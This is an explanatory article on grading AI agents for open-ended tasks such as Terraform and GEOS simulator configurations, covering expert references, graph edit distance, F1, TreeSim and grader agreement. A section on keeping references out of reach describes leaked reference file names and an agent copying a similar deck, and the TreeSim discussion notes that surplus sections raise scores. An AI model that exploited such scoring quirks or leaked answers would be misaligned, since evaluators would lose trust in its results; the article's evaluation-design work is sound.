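# Evaluating AI agents on tasks with no single correct answer: expert references, partial credit and validity

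## Why some agent tasks have many acceptable answers

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as a terminal or a browser, to finish a task. Researchers and companies evaluate agents by setting them tasks and grading the results. When a task has one right answer, as an arithmetic problem does, a program can grade it by checking for that answer. But much of the work people give agents has no single right answer. Two competent professionals asked for the same cloud set-up, simulator input file, dataset analysis or written report would hand in different things. One basic difference between evaluating agents and evaluating language models, according to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), is that agents' tasks are harder and more realistic, and usually have no single correct answer.

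Evaluators commonly score open-ended tasks by having experts write or approve a solution and then measuring how close the agent's work comes to it. But an agent can do the job well with work that looks nothing like the experts' solution, or hand in a near copy that doesn't work.

### From brief to average score

*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method) called AMBIG-IAC. Its 300 tasks concern Terraform, a tool that creates servers, databases and networks at a cloud provider from descriptions that engineers write in text files.

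These evaluations start with a brief, the task description the agent receives. For AMBIG-IAC, a language model rewrote precise engineering instructions as requests a customer might make. One instruction asked for a weighted routing policy to split users between two replicas of a main database. In the rewritten brief, the user says the database is getting slow for people in other regions and wants faster reads worldwide.

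Next, the agent attempts the task, during which it may ask a limited number of yes/no questions. A second language model plays the user and answers them by consulting the solution on file. The agent's final submission, called the artifact, is in this case a list of cloud resources, the connections between them and their settings. A program scores the task by comparing the artifact with the reference configuration, a complete, checked solution that experts have made or approved. Yang and colleagues report the mean score over all 300 tasks.

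Their own method of choosing questions averaged 64.7 out of 100 for structure after five questions with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tried. This score could mean that a third of the set-ups are useless, or that nearly all of them would work but differ from the references. Terraform's own checks don't settle which is true, because a set-up can pass them without being what the user wanted. About 90% of the set-ups passed at the first attempt, whichever method of asking questions had produced them.

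Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and recommends running several, because an agent's behavior changes from run to run. The guide also separates the transcript, a record of everything the agent did and said, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader can be a program, a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades what the agent produced.

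### The slow database

The database brief serves as a running example. Its reference configuration has a main database, two replicas (copies that receive the main database's updates and can answer read requests) and two weighted address records. An address record tells a user's computer which machine to contact, and weighted records divide users among several machines in set proportions. Each record points to one of the replicas, so read requests go to the replicas instead of the main database.

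Suppose two agents respond. Answer A replaces the whole arrangement with a multi-region database cluster, a managed service that keeps copies of the data in several parts of the world and serves readers from them. It works, although it has no weighted records. Answer B matches the reference except that both address records point at the main database. The replicas cost money, but no reader reaches them, so people in other regions wait as long as before.

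The brief and the outline of the reference come from AMBIG-IAC, but A and B are illustrative examples, not recorded agent outputs.

### Where the extra answers come from

Answer A is acceptable because several designs can meet one specification. The user wants fast reads and doesn't care how the engineer achieves them. A simpler example comes from *ALRM* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robot arms with language models and includes the instruction to move all objects to a basket. The robot can pick them up in any order, so a grader that accepts only one stored sequence of actions will mark correct work as wrong. The annotators for *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found enough such cases to give them their own label, "Correct but Different", which they applied to 54 plans that solved the task by a different route from the reference. A program that looks for a match handles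 these answers poorly, but anyone who knows the requirements can still check them, for example by seeing whether the objects are in the basket.

Incomplete requirements create a harder problem. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) show how much a description can leave unspecified. They started with a finished computer model of an oil reservoir with 300,000 cells and had an agent describe it in three ways: a detailed prompt meant to reproduce it exactly, a technical report, and a summary in the style of a journal article. Three new agents each rebuilt the model from one of the descriptions. All three simulations ran and showed plausible flow, but none matched the original.

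- The agent with the detailed prompt got the geometry and the wells right. It used the specified random seed but drew the random numbers in another order, so individual cells had different rock properties.
- The agent with the technical report treated oil and water as incompressible. The original had inherited compressible fluids from a default setting in the software, which nobody had chosen and which the report therefore left out. Water now slid quickly beneath the oil, where in the original the two had mixed.
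- The agent with the journal-style summary also made the fluids incompressible. It moved the producing wells as well, and shaped the rock dome differently, which changed the volume of the reservoir.

None of these agents contradicted its description. With only one rebuild per description, we can't tell how often agents diverge this way, but human experts can diverge too. Lie and colleagues cite SPE11, a comparison project on storing carbon dioxide underground. Its organizers wrote an unusually detailed problem description to prevent ambiguity, but results from the 18 teams still varied, and unreported set-up choices mattered at least as much as reported ones.

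Sometimes a brief omits a detail by mistake. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. The fix is for the brief to include everything the grader checks.

More detail helps less when experts disagree about what is best. The clearest evidence comes from studies that give many research teams the same data and hypothesis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reviews three such studies. Twenty-nine teams with one soccer dataset disagreed about the size of an effect and its statistical significance. Seventy-three teams testing a claim about social policy disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Among 164 finance teams, the variation between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. The paper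 also describes repeating the finance exercise with 150 AI agents on trading data for one fund, and the agents disagreed much as the human teams had.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) makes it less likely that a loose brief fully explains the differences between these teams. Its AI analysts received the dataset, the hypothesis and an exact statement of the quantity to estimate, but they still differed in which variables they controlled for, which regression they ran and how they pooled the years. If an evaluator specified those choices in the brief, the evaluator would be taking a side in a professional dispute, and the task would no longer test the agent's judgment on it.

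Experts also disagree when grading. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that each of nine experts had given to business proposals. Without examples, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. Adding each expert's written criteria to information about the expert's background worsened the match for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit and that a single stable standard may not exist. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalizing, which weakens the result on written criteria.

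Anthropic's guide recommends tasks on which two experts, working independently, would agree whether an attempt passes. That works for the robot and its basket, but applied strictly it would rule out many research and analysis tasks. The guide acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive.

### Two ways to get the grade wrong

Write *V* for the set of all artifacts that meet a task's real requirements, and *r* for the reference. If the experts did their job, *r* belongs to *V*, usually with a lot of company. Any other member of *V* is a valid alternative. A scorer that passes or fails artifacts can then make two kinds of error:

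- False rejection: the artifact is in *V*, and the scorer fails it.
- False acceptance: the artifact is outside *V*, and the scorer passes it.

A scorer that passes only exact copies of *r* never accepts faulty work, but it rejects every valid alternative, including answer A. A scorer that passes anything Terraform can deploy would accept both A and B, since Terraform allows two records to point at the same database. A scorer could instead pass any answer close enough to *r*, but if its measure of closeness puts B nearer to *r* than A, any cut-off that admits A also admits B. Partial credit, a score between zero and full marks, reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, because A still gets too little and B too much.

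Both errors occur in practice, at rates that vary widely between benchmarks. Anthropic describes a false rejection on a flight-booking task. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation recorded a failure. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports both errors together. The researchers altered the data behind a question so that the evidence supported a different answer, then graded agents against the original answer key. Agents got zero for following the new evidence and full credit for sticking to the old answer.

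The evaluator partly decides which answers *V* includes. Yang and colleagues distinguish the large set of configurations that fit the user's words from the one target the user has in mind, and they do not treat different architectures as interchangeable. On that view, A is wrong because this user wanted replicas and the agent could have found that out by asking. A user who cares only about speed would consider A right. When experts disagree about quality, each in effect has a different *V*, which is one argument for scoring against a panel of experts.

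Machine translation faced the problem of multiple acceptable answers long before AI agents did. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) observed that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, and scored a system by the words and phrases it shared with several human translations of each sentence. A human translator still scored only 0.35 out of 1 against four such translations, and 0.26 against two. Many evaluations still rely on one reference answer. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) had several experts agree on each reference answer, and acknowledges that a single agreed answer cannot cover everything acceptable.

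### Validity, reliability and agreement between graders

The joint testing standards of the American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) stresses that interpretation and use belong together in this definition, so a test is valid or invalid only for a particular purpose. The AMBIG-IAC average is decent evidence that one way of asking questions recovers a hidden target better than another, since all methods are compared using the same references and simulated user, but it is poor evidence of how many set-ups would have satisfied a real customer.

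Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when the run, the grader or the sample of tasks changes. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models doing a data analysis gave different results between runs with identical settings. Averaging makes scores much more reliable. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 80% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, but comparing the averages from two halves of the tasks gave a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A benchmark can therefore rank agents reliably even if its individual verdicts vary between repetitions.

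Averaging does not fix a score that measures the wrong thing. A program that compares artifacts with *r* gives the same file the same score every time, so if it underrates answer A once, it always will. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that when human or model graders all see the same distorted input, they can agree perfectly, but their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

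Agreement between graders is still worth measuring, and the raw percentage flatters it, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader passes work. Suppose two graders grade the same 100 artifacts and each passes 90. They agree on 84 passes and 4 failures, so observed agreement is 0.88. By chance, both would pass an artifact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each grader had passed 50 of the 100, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa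 of 0.76.

This form of kappa fits only two fixed graders who both score every artifact. For larger or changing groups of graders, Caban recommends the related measures Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share without such a figure may be lower in the whole literature.

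## How experts make a reference configuration

Experts can write a reference configuration specially for a test, or evaluators can borrow one from experts' published work. Evaluators who borrow don't have to solve the problem again, but they still have to turn it into a test. For *CloudEval-YAML*, a benchmark of cloud configuration files, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) picked problems by hand from official documentation, popular Stack Overflow questions and highly ranked blog posts. They then wrote a description and a test script for each problem and marked up its solution. The 337 problems, each with a simplified and a translated version, took over 1,200 hours, or about three and a half hours per problem.

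Reference configurations can also come from simulator tutorials. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 46 tasks taken from the tutorials and advanced examples for GEOS, an open-source simulator of rock and fluids underground. Each example includes an input deck, the set of files that defines a simulation. The deck is the reference, and a written description of the same simulation is the brief.

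### Drafting and review

*Response drift across frontier large language models* used references written from scratch. The study tested chat answers, not agents' configurations, but the same steps would work for either. An expert with at least five years' experience in the field drafted each of the 62 answers. At least two other experts checked the draft for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and revision continued until every reviewer agreed that it captured the essential content of a high-quality response. The answers also had to be of similar length (150 to 400 words) and neutral in style, to limit the advantage for models that write like the experts. The drafters confirmed in writing that they had no connection with the companies whose models were tested.

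This sort of agreement shows only that the reviewer found the draft acceptable. The same reviewer might have written something quite different, so the researchers concede that one reference can't cover every valid answer.

The researchers had 47 people rate how faithfully ten models' answers preserved the references. Eight of the models averaged 78–81% deviation, on a scale where random ratings would average 50%. Some of that deviation could come from good answers that differed from the experts' references. They argue that style alone can't explain the pattern, because the gap between the best two models and the rest ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points on questions with identically styled references. But some answers could still have had different, equally valid content. The researchers suggest using several references per question in future.

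### When the experts disagree

Some teams settle disagreements by discussion and a vote. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, used this method for its grading instructions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure for labeling model responses. A senior expert decides each disputed item, and the team uses patterns of disagreement to improve the labeling protocol. If reasonable experts disagree fundamentally, a larger group decides. The result is still a single label, which doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

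Larger panels often use the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. As *The COMET Handbook* explains, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's responses, and answer again, usually over several rounds. Anonymity prevents a dominant person from swaying the group, but people may still follow the majority. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a Delphi study with emergency-department clinicians, acknowledges that participants may have changed their answers because they assumed the majority must be right. Others may have changed theirs because a colleague raised something they hadn't thought of, which is how the method is supposed to work, but readers can't tell from the final figures which reason applied.

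Suppose ten engineers rate, from 1 to 9, how essential weighted address records are to the slow-database task. Five answer 2, because they would use a managed cluster, and five answer 8. The average is 5, a rating none of them gave. If three of the engineers who answered 2 change to 8 in the next round, the organizers can report 80% agreement that weighted records are essential. An agent that submits answer A, the managed cluster, then loses marks for a design that half the panel originally preferred.

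*Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* warns about artificial consensus of this kind and recommends looking for clusters of opinion instead. Panelists also drop out, and if dissenters are more likely to leave, agreement will rise without anyone changing their mind. The Delphi process behind *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a guideline for reporting consensus methods, started with 72 recruits, of whom 58 completed the first round and 51 the third.

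Some Delphi studies do not aim for consensus. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, on public involvement in health research, let panelists explain their views and looked for areas of conflict. People making a reference can likewise keep everyone's first-round answers and reasons, then leave a disputed field open or score agents against the whole panel.

### Running the reference and recording its history

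Experts can approve a configuration that turns out to be infeasible, so somebody has to run it. Xu and colleagues use each reference to develop and verify the test script for its problem. If a reference fails its test script, at least one of them is wrong. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on questions about company data, reports that rerunning the stored query for all 453 questions that involve tables returned the stored answer every time. Three people also reviewed a sample of 200 questions and, by majority vote, found every reference answer correct and every question unambiguous.

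In simulation, a successful run is weaker evidence that the configuration is correct. In GEOS, if an author misspells the name of the zone where fluid enters, the deck can still run, but without the fluid source. So an expert also has to check that the results make sense.

The reference also needs a record of where it came from, who reviewed it, which software version it runs on and what has changed since. Ho and colleagues rewrote their briefs partway through the project and had to rerun the baselines, because they found that comparisons between runs on the old and new versions were invalid.

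### Marking which fields may vary

An annotated reference shows how far an answer may depart from it in each field. In CloudEval-YAML, an unmarked field must match exactly, a field marked as a wildcard can have any value, and a third kind of mark lists the allowed values, such as either of two versions of Ubuntu.

Simulator decks need one more kind of mark because some fields depend on others. In a GEOS deck, the author names a region of rock in one place and uses that name elsewhere to tell the solver where to work. The name can be anything, but it must be the same in both places.

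Here is how an expert might mark three fields in the slow-database reference:

| Field | Value in the reference | Mark | What to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of each replica | "replica-1", "replica-2" | Free | Any name |
| Weight of each address record | 50 | Allowed range | 25 to 75 |
| Target of each address record | The address of one replica | Dependent | The address of a replica defined in the same answer, with a different replica for each record |

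An unmarked field, such as the choice of weighted routing, is required. The range for the weights is a judgment call, because weights of 1 and 99 would deploy successfully but send almost every reader to the same replica.

The rule for targets catches answer B, whose records both point at the main database. The marks don't help answer A, because it has no address records. Annotation allows for different values within one design, so a different design needs its own reference or another grading method.

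### Choices missing from the brief

When a reference contains a choice that the brief doesn't disclose and the agent can't work out, the evaluator is scoring a guess. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found several such choices in BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. One brief asked for the correlation between gene length and average expression in protein-coding genes, but the reference program first filtered the genes by expression level. Another asked the agent to compare disease and control samples, but the reference also adjusted for sex. A third reference silently dropped two samples. In each case, an agent that followed the brief exactly could get a different answer from the reference.

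Experts had reviewed the task with the dropped samples but missed the problem. Tu and colleagues caught it with BenchGuard, a tool that gives a language model the brief, the reference, the scoring script and the software environment, and prompts it to find inconsistencies between them. All five models they tried flagged the missing samples. The tool also helped them find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks that had been through several rounds of expert review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one, the brief specified a 1,000 Hz data file, but the reference used a different file sampled at 100 Hz.

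Tu and colleagues attribute many of these errors to solution fixation, in which designers get stuck on their own solution, and to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the dropped samples, because whoever wrote the reference probably had a sound reason for leaving them out.

References generated by software can contain cruder errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined a task set in which the stored solution contradicted the request in 360 of 945 checkable tasks (38%). Often the program that generated the tasks had picked one random value, such as a product number, for the request and another for the solution. The researchers rebuilt the solutions from the requests.

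Choices that nobody knowingly made are the hardest to disclose. One example is the default compressibility in the oil-reservoir model of Lie and colleagues. Their agent, JutulGPT, had built the original model under the guidance of a user, who asked it to consult on important decisions and state every assumption. It asked about porosity, viscosity, the wells and much else, but it neither asked about compressibility nor logged it as an assumption, because its code used the simulator's default.

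The three rebuilt models differed more from the original as the descriptions became more abstract. Lie and colleagues regard the differences as acceptable interpretations rather than mistakes, but a grader comparing the rebuilt models with the original would still have marked them down. A human expert who relies on a default can also leave a choice unstated. Lie and colleagues suggest that their agent keep a checklist of every setting left at the software's default, then log each one or ask the user to confirm it.

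### Fuller briefs, questions and unscored fields

Ho and colleagues tried removing information deliberately. They sorted the values in eight GEOS references into four tiers:

- software defaults, such as the output format
- standard numerical settings, such as the solver's tolerance
- physical values that an expert could infer, such as porosity
- values that define the problem, such as the geometry and the applied loads

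One version of their agent scored 0.829 out of 1 for similarity to the references when the first two tiers were removed from the briefs, and 0.835 when the third tier was removed as well, which cut the text by half. It had scored 0.921 with full briefs, but that figure averages three runs on 17 tasks, while the others come from one run on eight, so it is unclear how much the missing information affected the score. *AM-Bench* (2026) is better designed to measure this effect. It pairs each of its 48 full briefs with six versions that leave something out, so evaluators can compare results on the same task.

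The simplest remedy is a more detailed brief. It suits choices that an agent couldn't reasonably infer, such as which samples to exclude, but it also narrows the task. Ho and colleagues note that an agent given a fully detailed brief only has to translate a specification into the simulator's language.

A more detailed brief may not remove the differences between experts. The SPE11 teams' simulations of carbon dioxide storage still varied despite the precautions described in *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025). Four likely participants tested early drafts of the brief, and all prospective participants could then suggest corrections. The organizers also held two workshops before the final deadline to compare results and resolve ambiguities.

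Evaluators can instead keep the brief short and let the agent ask questions, as AMBIG-IAC does, but the agent then has to notice that something is missing and ask rather than guess. Ho and colleagues gave agents access to a simulated supervisor who had the full brief, but the agents consulted it in only 2 of 64 runs and mostly looked through other GEOS examples instead. For one task, 15 of the 26 values missing from the brief appeared somewhere in those examples. *LHAW* (2026) tells agents directly that critical information may be missing and that the grader will look for exact answers. That makes the test fairer, but it no longer fully measures whether the agent notices the gap for itself, as a realistic test would.

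Leaving a field unscored avoids both problems and is the right choice for settings that don't affect the result, such as how often the simulator saves its output. Leaving all defaults unscored is risky, because some do affect the result. In the reservoir model, for example, changing the default compressibility altered how the water moved. Before deciding not to score a field, an evaluator can vary it, rerun the reference and see whether anything important changes.

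### Keeping the reference out of reach

An agent that finds the reference can copy it, and a high score then means very little. Ho and colleagues let their agents read GEOS's source files, so they had to block the reference decks and the matching tutorial pages. An early version of the notes they compiled for the agent from earlier runs also leaked information, because it contained the file names of 13 of the 17 validation tasks. They added an automatic scan to catch such leaks.

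Examples that closely resemble a reference are harder to deal with. For one task, the agent could still read a different deck for the same textbook problem, and in a run that Ho and colleagues reproduce, it copied that deck's structure and changed the values. The score then reflects skill at adapting an example more than skill at writing a deck, though this isn't cheating, since engineers work this way too.

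*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of coding and office tasks, adds the grading material to the agent's working environment only after the agent has finished. AM-Bench's workspace likewise excludes the developers' notes on what they removed from each brief. WorkSurface-Bench's human reviewers checked that the questions didn't hint at the answers.

None of this helps if a model saw the reference in training. Solutions borrowed from tutorials or Stack Overflow were public before the test existed, and later models can train on a new reference once someone publishes it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* is releasing all 62 of its references under an open license so that others can judge their quality. Evaluators could publish a sample and keep the rest private, but outsiders would then have to trust that the hidden references are as good as the published ones.

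## Measuring how close a configuration is to one reference

A program that compares an answer with a reference first has to work out which parts of the two correspond. Most programs of this kind take four steps:

1. Normalize both files, so that differences nobody cares about (names, number formats) disappear.
2. Match each part of the answer with a part of the reference.
3. Score each matched pair.
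4. Charge for missing parts, which only the reference has, and for surplus parts, which only the answer has.

The program then usually scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

In AMBIG-IAC, the normalizing step gives every cloud resource a new name made from its type and a number. One model might call a private network "main_vpc" and another might call it "vpc1", but both names become the same label. The step doesn't change the architecture, because Yang and colleagues want two configurations to count as equal only when they describe the same design.

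Matching is harder when several parts look alike. The slow-database reference contains three databases and an answer may too, so the program has to pair them up. *Text2Arch* (2026), a dataset for turning written descriptions into architecture diagrams, pairs boxes with similar labels using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. A greedy program instead takes the most similar pair first and repeats with what is left. Suppose part X in the answer has a similarity of 0.9 to reference part 1 and 0.8 to reference part 2, while part Y has a similarity of 0.8 to part 1 and 0.1 to part 2. The greedy program pairs X with 1, which leaves Y with 2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs X with 2 and Y with 1, for a total of 1.6. Greedy matching is faster, but it can underrate an answer whose parts resemble each other.

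### Graph edit distance

AMBIG-IAC's structural score treats a configuration as a graph. Each resource is a node labeled with its type, and an arrow runs from each resource to any resource it depends on. The graph edit distance is the smallest total cost of edits that turn one graph into the other. Adding or removing a part costs 1, and so does adding or removing a link. Replacing a part with one of a different type costs 1, and replacing it with one of the same type is free. The score is:

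structure = 1 − distance / D

where D is the number of parts and links in both graphs together. D is what it would cost to delete the whole reference and build the answer from nothing.

Finding the smallest distance can take a very long time for large graphs, so Yang and colleagues stop the search after 30 seconds per task and use the smallest distance found by then. For a large configuration, the program may therefore overstate the distance and give too low a score.

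To score the slow-database answers, we need the full reference. It has six parts: a main database, two replicas, two weighted address records and the zone that holds the records (a part not mentioned so far). It also has six links. Each replica depends on the main database, and each record depends on the zone and on the replica it points to.

Answer B has the same six parts, but both its records point at the main database. Correcting it means removing two links and adding two, so the distance is 4. D is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, and the score is 1 − 4/24 = 0.83.

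Answer A is the multi-region cluster. Say it has five parts joined by four links: a global cluster, two regional clusters that belong to it, and one database server in each region. None of these part types occurs in the reference. The smallest set of edits that turns the reference into Answer A replaces five parts and removes one part and two links, for a distance of 8. D is 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21, so the score is 1 − 8/21 = 0.62.

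So B, the copy that helps nobody, scores higher than A, the design that works. This ranking doesn't depend on the exact formula. Dividing by the size of the reference alone (12) would give B 0.67 and A 0.33. AMBIG-IAC's links carry no labels, so A's links can replace the reference's links without adding to the distance. If each link had a type, each of A's four links would add 1 to the distance, and A's score would fall to 0.43 while B's stayed at 0.83.

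Skipping the graph matching and simply listing the links by type, such as "address record to database", would make the scoring worse. Terraform gives replicas and main databases the same type, so a record that points at the main database would look the same as one that points at a replica, and B would get full marks.

A's score of 0.62 is also surprisingly high for an answer that shares no part type with the reference. It is this high because D counts a replaced part as 2 (one deletion and one addition), while the distance counts it as 1. Six unrelated parts, wired in the same shape as the reference, would score 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. Any answer with at least one part scores above zero. Yang and colleagues write that a score of 0.55 means the answer has closed just over half the distance to the reference, which is true of the formula but easy to misread as "half right". Evaluators can find out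 what a low score looks like by using the program to score answers to other tasks against this reference.

### Exact-match F1 over parts and values

The structural score ignores settings, such as the size of a database server. Yang and colleagues score these separately. Their program turns each configuration into a bag of items, one for each resource and one for each setting. A setting's item records the resource type, the setting's name and its value. The program then counts the items that occur in both bags, including repeats. If the reference has three subnets and the answer has two, at most two match.

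With *m* matched items, precision is *m* divided by the number of items in the answer, and recall is *m* divided by the number in the reference. Surplus items lower precision and missing items lower recall. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference bag has 18 items: six parts, two settings for each of the three databases, and three settings for each of the two address records. An answer leaves out one replica, which removes three items, and sets the weights to 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 50. Its bag has 15 items, and 13 of them match the reference. Precision is 13/15 = 0.87, recall is 13/18 = 0.72 and F1 is 0.79. The changed weights do no harm, and the annotated reference in the previous section would have accepted them, raising F1 to 0.91.

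Values must match exactly, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters or 1 versus 1.0. Yang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the network address ranges 10.0.0.0/16 and 10.1.0.0/16 look almost the same but describe different networks. The program leaves out names, descriptions and identifiers because these can differ between correct answers. It also leaves out any setting that refers to another resource, since the structural score already covers these links.

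B's only error is where its records point, and that last exclusion leaves that setting out of the bag. B's F1 is therefore 1 if its other values match. A's F1 is 0 because an item can match only if its resource type does.

| Answer | Does it solve the user's problem? | Distance | Structure | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, multi-region cluster | Yes | 8 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B, records point at the main database | No | 4 | 0.83 | 1 |

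### What AMBIG-IAC measured

Yang and colleagues took their 300 tasks from an older benchmark, IaC-Eval, and used Terraform's planning command to check and repair the reference programs. Three experts then inspected 100 of the rewritten briefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the new briefs 0.78 for naturalness and 0.89 for ambiguity, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for the original instructions. Consistency with the reference was 0.99, so the reference is almost always a reasonable response to the brief. The ratings don't measure how many other responses would also be reasonable, but the high ambiguity rating suggests there are many.

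In the method that Yang and colleagues propose for choosing yes/no questions, the agent drafts ten different configurations, finds where they disagree, and asks about a disagreement that splits the drafts evenly. It then discards the drafts that the answer rules out. With five questions and Claude Opus 4.6, this method got the structural score of 64.7 mentioned earlier, compared with 57.7 for the best rival method tried with that model. Its F1, also out of 100, was 32.3, compared with 30.1 for that rival. The proposed method had the best structural score with all five models tested and the best F1 with four of them. With GPT-4o-mini, a costlier rival, which Yang and colleagues report only for that model, had a slightly higher F1 of 22.7, compared with 22.0. Raising the limit from five questions to 15 with GPT-4o-mini lifted the proposed method's structural score from 49.0 to 54.8 and its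 F1 from 22.0 to 26.5.

Better questions explain only part of this lead. The rival methods write a new configuration at the end, whereas this one normally returns a surviving draft. When Yang and colleagues made their method write a new configuration too, its structural score at 15 questions fell from 54.8 to 49.1, compared with 46.3 for the best rival. About two-thirds of the structural lead therefore came from returning a draft. The F1 lead hardly changed, so the questions seem to help with values.

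The low F1 scores are hard to interpret because the F1 program counts an address range that differs from the reference as an error, even though the prompt that generates the questions forbids asking about address ranges or regions. Unless the brief gives the range, the agent can only guess. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching lowers every method's scores, but argue that comparisons remain fair.

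Terraform's own checks can't replace the comparison with the reference. After one repair, the share of set-ups that passed them rose from about 90% to 97–99% for every method, so the pass rates can't be used to tell which method understood the user. A language model also converted each agent's specification into Terraform code, with instructions to fill in sensible defaults and to prioritize passing the checks over completeness. Some specifications that passed may therefore have been unusable as the agent wrote them.

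### TreeSim

GEOS input decks need a different measure because they are nested. A deck is made of XML elements, each with a tag (its kind), some attributes (named values) and perhaps further elements inside it, called its children. Ho and colleagues compare decks with TreeSim, which starts at the innermost elements and works outward. The score of an element is:

s = 0.3*a* + 0.7*c* − 0.1 × *n*ₑ / (*n*ᵣ + *n*ₑ)

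- *a* is attribute similarity: the number of attributes with equivalent values in both elements, divided by the number of different attributes that occur in either.
- *c* is the mean score of the reference element's children, where a child missing from the answer counts as 0.
- *n*ᵣ is the number of children in the reference element.
- *n*ₑ is the number of surplus children in the answer.

An element without children scores *a*, and the program keeps every score between 0 and 1. The score of the outermost element is the score of the deck. The program matches children greedily, regardless of their order, but only if they have the same tag. Numbers have to agree to within about one part in a million, so in practice TreeSim tolerates only differences in how the same number is written.

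In the previous section's example, a misspelled name leaves a simulation without its fluid source. Suppose the deck has ten top-level sections, one of which defines two zones, "source" and "sink", with three attributes each. The answer misspells "source" where it defines the zone and gets everything else right.

- The misspelled zone has two of three attributes right, so it scores 0.67.
- The section scores 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.67 + 1)/2 = 0.88, if we count a section without attributes of its own as a full attribute match.
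- The deck scores 0.3 + 0.7 × (9 + 0.88)/10 = 0.99.

No fluid enters the simulation, but the deck loses only one hundredth of a point. The name matters because another section uses it, but TreeSim compares each element only with its counterpart in the reference and doesn't check whether names agree within the answer. For the same reason, a deck that renamed the zone consistently would run perfectly but lose marks in both places.

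TreeSim also penalizes missing parts much more than surplus ones. In a deck with ten top-level sections, the penalty is 0.07 for leaving one out and 0.009 for adding one that doesn't belong. An agent that is unsure whether a section is needed should therefore include it. Graph edit distance penalizes both errors equally.

### Scores for simulator decks, by agents and people

Ho and colleagues used TreeSim to test SIGA, a set of add-ons for a coding agent. The add-ons include notes on GEOS vocabulary, a documentation search, a tool that checks a deck against GEOS's formal rules, and a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid deck. On ten difficult held-out tasks, the agent averaged 0.720 without add-ons and 0.789 with the best version of SIGA, over three runs each.

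Two tasks account for almost all of this gain. The plain agent scored 0.355 on a wellbore simulation and 0.541 on a simulation of proppant, the sand that holds a fracture open, and SIGA raised these scores to 0.761 and 0.825. The differences on the other eight tasks nearly cancel out. The plain agent occasionally submitted an empty or unreadable deck, which scores zero, and SIGA mostly prevented that. So SIGA makes the agent more reliable but, as Ho and colleagues also stress, doesn't make a typical deck noticeably closer to the reference. They also report in their summary that SIGA cut the variation between runs about sixteenfold, but that figure is for a version that averaged 0.768. The version that reached 0.789 cut it about sevenfold.

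On one tutorial task, the plain agent and all five versions of SIGA tested each scored 0.013. When six set-ups get the same tiny score, an evaluator should check the task's reference and scoring program before blaming the agents.

On the 17 easier tasks, the plain agent averaged 0.910 and the best version of SIGA averaged 0.921, a difference within the variation between runs. Despite these high averages, only 7 of 51 decks from the plain agent and 6 of 51 with SIGA matched the reference completely. According to a model's classification of the remaining errors, wrong attribute values persisted under every version, while missing sections became rarer and surplus material more common. TreeSim penalizes missing sections more than surplus ones, so having surplus sections instead of missing ones raises the score.

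With the shortened briefs from the previous section, SIGA scored about 0.83 whether or not the brief gave physical values such as porosity. Either the agent recovered those values from other GEOS examples, or TreeSim gives so little weight to a few wrong values that the drop in score was too small to distinguish from noise.

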